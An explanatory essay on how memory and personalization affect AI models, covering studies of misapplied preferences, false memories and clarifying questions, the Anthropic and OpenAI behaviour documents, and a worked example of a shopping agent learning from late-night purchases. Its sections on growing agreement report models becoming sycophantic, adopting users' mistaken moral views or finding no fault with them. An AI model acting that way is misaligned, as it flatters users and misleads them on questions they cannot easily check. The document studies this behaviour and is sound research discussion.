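Researchers can recover some of the missing numbers in narrow tasks. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models with an explicit Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. The comparison is possible because each flight has only four features, such as price and number of stops, and the simulated user gives each a fixed weight. *Value of Information* (2026), which also uses flights, prompts a model to estimate a probability distribution over the user's preference and to write a clarifying question. Someone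 still has to check those estimates against what users turn out to want.

Nobody can list the features in advance in ordinary conversation, but a designer can measure how strongly a note affects an answer by making the same request with and without it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) did this with a note that the user enjoys a lively home and often organizes small reunions. The user asked about buying something for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the note and became much more likely with it.

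### True preferences in the wrong setting

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. In one pair, the user accepts no coffee except hand-poured cups from a single origin, and asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in one version and only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both versions when it could pick from four replies, but when it wrote its own answer for the user with little credit, it advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later.

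The models wrote suitable answers to both situations in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of pairs. In 71 to 92 percent, they used the preference both times. A stricter instruction reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences from 11.5 to 3.6 percent in the multiple-choice version, but the models still overused preferences when writing their own answers. The scores are somewhat harsh because Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, which are sometimes sensible. A language model also did the grading. But the scoring probably doesn't explain most of a gap this large.

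The notes in these tests were true, so checking them for accuracy wouldn't have helped. Recording the setting in which a preference arose might help a little, but the models already had information about the current situation and often chose the right reply when it was shown to them.

Memory can also make a system accept things that never happened. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether older models would go along with false memories. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. Across all 1,700 questions, about half of which tested for repetitive answers, adding memory lowered scores by 26 to 61 percent. One cause was that the memory systems usually retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant.

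### Growing agreement

Bensal and colleagues measured how memory affects a model's willingness to contradict the user. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, and then asked the model a related question with a known answer. For the moral questions, the known answer reflected a strong consensus among people who had rated the dilemmas. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had got right without any context. (The small rates in the first row come from running the questions repeatedly.)

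| What the model read before the question | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The commercial memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0 had all processed the same conversation that the model read in the second row, so the user's opinion alone can't explain the difference. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes from each moral conversation, about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It tended to keep the user's beliefs and lose the assistant's replies. When the simulated assistant criticized the user's view instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent. When the user also admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9 percent. The wording that introduced the notes also contributed,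 but less than their content.

Those conversations were artificial, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar effect with real ones. They gave 38 American college students a chatbot for two weeks and collected about 90 queries from each. They then had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history, and counted how often the models found no fault with the person asking. Profiles made from the history increased this rate by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

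In the same study, students rated how well two of the models had understood their political views. Of these students, 71 percent rated GPT-4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate, and 45 percent rated Claude Sonnet 4 that way. A model's political explanations moved toward a student's views only when it had inferred those views correctly.

By contrast, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalization made no significant difference to how often eight of nine models agreed with a user's wrong answer on philosophy exam questions, and the same was true of seven of nine in law. This is compatible with the small effects on science in the table. Memory seems to increase agreement mostly on questions of advice and morals, where users can't easily look up the answer and so are less likely to notice the effect.

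Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more agreeable after reading synthetic conversations that didn't come from the student. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate the two causes by giving models profiles that either match the user or don't. A designer can run the same check by swapping profiles between users. If the increase remains, the assistant isn't responding to anything it has learned about the person.

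### Whether models ask

A note that might be wrong does less harm if the assistant asks the user before relying on it. Studies disagree about whether models ask too little or too much. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask what the user meant, and that they ask even less often when given retrieved text. If that also holds for retrieved memories, a memory system would make the assistant less likely to ask the questions that could correct its notes. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which ten models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations.

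*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Under its rule, a system should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask only if no such action exists. For example, an agent choosing an apartment doesn't need to know whether the user cares more about light or quiet if the same apartment is best either way. On 4,320 constructed tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6 percent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it should have acted.

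The disagreement probably arose because Li and colleagues offered asking as a possible response, whereas a model in an ordinary conversation has to ask without being offered that option. Wording had a large effect even within their tests. Spelling out what each response had to contain raised the share of pairs of similar tasks that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 77 to 98 percent. So a designer can't conclude that a model is sure just because it doesn't ask.

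Models differ most when the evidence is poor. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether eight models acted, hedged or sought confirmation as appropriate. The gap between closed and open-weight models was 4 percentage points when the user's preference was well established, 17 when it was uncertain and 25 when the user had revised it.

### Written rules as the default

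An assistant that sets aside a doubtful note needs something else to act on. For public chatbots, that is usually a set of written rules from the developer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, version of October 27, 2025) does the same for OpenAI's models. Both companies say their models don't always behave as described.

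Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents give largely similar guidance on implied wishes. In Anthropic's, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goal behind it, and unstated standards, such as keeping to the programming language the user has chosen. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI wants its models to consider intent, context and the user's history. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate.

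OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they limit what an assistant may infer. OpenAI lets a model change some defaults, such as tone and style, based on hints, including the user's history. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies that swearing is fine. But only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". In value learning terms, this is a permanent refusal to update. The model should not infer permission to mislead a user, however often that user rewards flattering answers. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, so Claude has to weigh more of these cases individually.

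Anthropic gives Claude a larger role than OpenAI gives its models in weighing a user's short-term wants against their longer-term interests. Claude should give weight to the user's long-term flourishing and encourage only the kinds of reliance the person "would endorse on reflection". It should do both without being paternalistic. OpenAI lets a model push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but the model must respect the user's final decision. It must never pursue a goal that the user's instructions don't state or logically require, however beneficial the goal seems.

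Under OpenAI's rules, users can override the defaults but not the safety rules above them, and a business that builds on the model can narrow users' choices. Anthropic similarly lets users adjust Claude within the limits that such a business allows. Askell and colleagues add that Claude should be warier of instructions that unlock unusual behavior than of instructions to be more careful.

### Five late-night purchases

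Suppose a personal agent can search for products and buy them once the user confirms. Over two weeks, the user confirms five purchases of about $40 each, all between midnight and 2 a.m. The agent could conclude that the user likes these products, that the user likes to shop at night, or that it no longer needs to ask. At least five explanations fit the record:

| Explanation | What the agent or its designer could check |
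|---|---|
| The user wants these things and is free at night | Stated working hours; whether the user keeps and uses the products |
| The user was tired or bored and will regret it | Returns, cancellations and complaints the next day |
| The user confirms whatever appears | Time between seeing the request and confirming it |
| The agent's own suggestions caused the purchases | Who raised each product; what happens when the agent suggests nothing |
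| Someone else was using the account | Device and delivery address; a question to the owner |

In its rules for agents, OpenAI warns that users may get into the habit of approving everything if an agent asks them to confirm trivial actions too often.

To see how much this matters, suppose that someone who wants such products confirms a suggestion 80 percent of the time, and someone who doesn't confirms it 30 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, five confirmations give

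(0.8/0.3)⁵ ≈ 135

to 1 that the user wants them. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that this user confirms everything at night. The odds fall to about 2.3 to 1, and the probability q that the confirmations are meaningless rises to 60 percent. If the designer starts with a 5 percent chance instead, the odds are about 6.9 to 1 and q is 24 percent.

The stakes depend on the lesson. Showing similar products a little more often does perhaps 1 unit of harm if the lesson is wrong, and ignoring a true preference forgoes 1 unit of benefit. The agent should therefore refuse to learn this lesson when q is above 50 percent. The designer's two guesses put q at 24 or 60 percent, on either side of that threshold, so the agent needs to check further. If the lesson is to buy without confirmation, an unwanted purchase that the user has to notice and return might do 20 units of harm, while an unnecessary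 tap to confirm does half a unit. The threshold is then about 2.4 percent, so the agent should refuse under either guess.

A written rule leads to the same answer more simply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, spending money is a side effect that must stay within limits the user has agreed to, and five separate approvals don't amount to such an agreement. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) builds a similar limit into a shopping agent. A second model reads the shopper's main concern and the product information, but not the instruction to complete the purchase. If it finds too little evidence that the product resolves the concern, the agent can only ask for confirmation. This would stop the purchase of a product that doesn't suit the shopper, but it wouldn't protect a half-asleep user from buying a suitable one.

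Suppose the agent has logged that it suggested four of the five products and that the user confirmed each within three seconds. The user searched for the fifth, a pair of headphones, and spent ten minutes comparing models. The agent should give the four quick confirmations no weight and count the headphones as one ordinary piece of evidence, which gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the user wants products of that kind. It also has to ignore quick rejections, because discarding only the quick confirmations would bias the result.

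The agent then acts as follows:

- It completes all five purchases, because the user approved them.
- It keeps asking before it buys anything, and shows the full price, the return deadline and a button to save the item until morning. This suits a user who wants the product and one who is tired, so the agent needn't work out which is true tonight.
- It stops suggesting products after midnight but still searches when the user asks.
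- The next afternoon, it lists the five purchases with their return deadlines and asks whether the user wants suggestions at night. The answer would change what it does, so the question is worth asking.
- It stores "compared three headphones and bought one", with the date, and not "enjoys late-night shopping".

If the user replies that they work nights and this is their afternoon, the agent can accept that at once. Later purchases at those hours then count as much as anyone else's daytime purchases, as long as the user has looked at the product.

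### The charge of paternalism

The user is an adult who spent their own money and confirmed the choice five times. A critic could say that an agent should not give those choices less weight because of the time of day. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an agent can't tell a bias from a wish by behavior alone, so calling a purchase an "impulse" partly reflects the designer's opinion of how people ought to shop. Giving less weight to choices made at certain hours would also most affect people with unusual schedules, such as night-shift workers and parents of small babies.

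The most direct reply is that the user got all five products and lost only a prediction about what they would want next. Askell and colleagues recognize a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and a purchase is clearly such a decision. The user hasn't yet decided what the agent should buy or suggest in future. It would be paternalistic to delay an order secretly, hide a product from the search results, or demand a reason, but the case for discounting evidence doesn't require any of that.

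This reply doesn't fully answer the critic, because suggestions influence what people buy. An agent that learns only from daytime choices favors what the user wants during the day, while one that learns from every tap favors what the user wants at 1 a.m. The second agent will then make more suggestions at that hour and collect more taps to learn from. The designer has to choose between these policies or let the user choose.

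Letting the user choose is the better answer, though it isn't neutral, since asking in the afternoon lets the user's daytime self decide. Suppose the user asks the agent at noon to block purchases after midnight, then at 1 a.m. asks it to lift the block. OpenAI's general rule is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person, which favors lifting the block. Anthropic's greater caution about loosening restrictions favors checking first, though less firmly. The agent could avoid the problem by asking at noon what it should do if the user changes their mind at night, and then following the user's own rule.

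An agent should also show users the conclusions it draws about them, alongside their stored memories, and drop those conclusions on request. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that users of current chatbots can read and delete stored memories, but that an inference goes beyond anything the user stated. A user who deletes "bought headphones" may not know that the agent has also concluded they are impulsive. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether systems stop using preferences that the user has explicitly removed.

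A designer can also check whether the discount reflects moral judgment by applying it to choices most people admire. If the user signs up for a gym, donates to charity or moves money into savings with a three-second tap at 1 a.m., the agent should infer as little from that as from the user buying the headphones. A designer who would let the agent learn from the donation but not from the headphones is judging the choice itself rather than its reliability as evidence.
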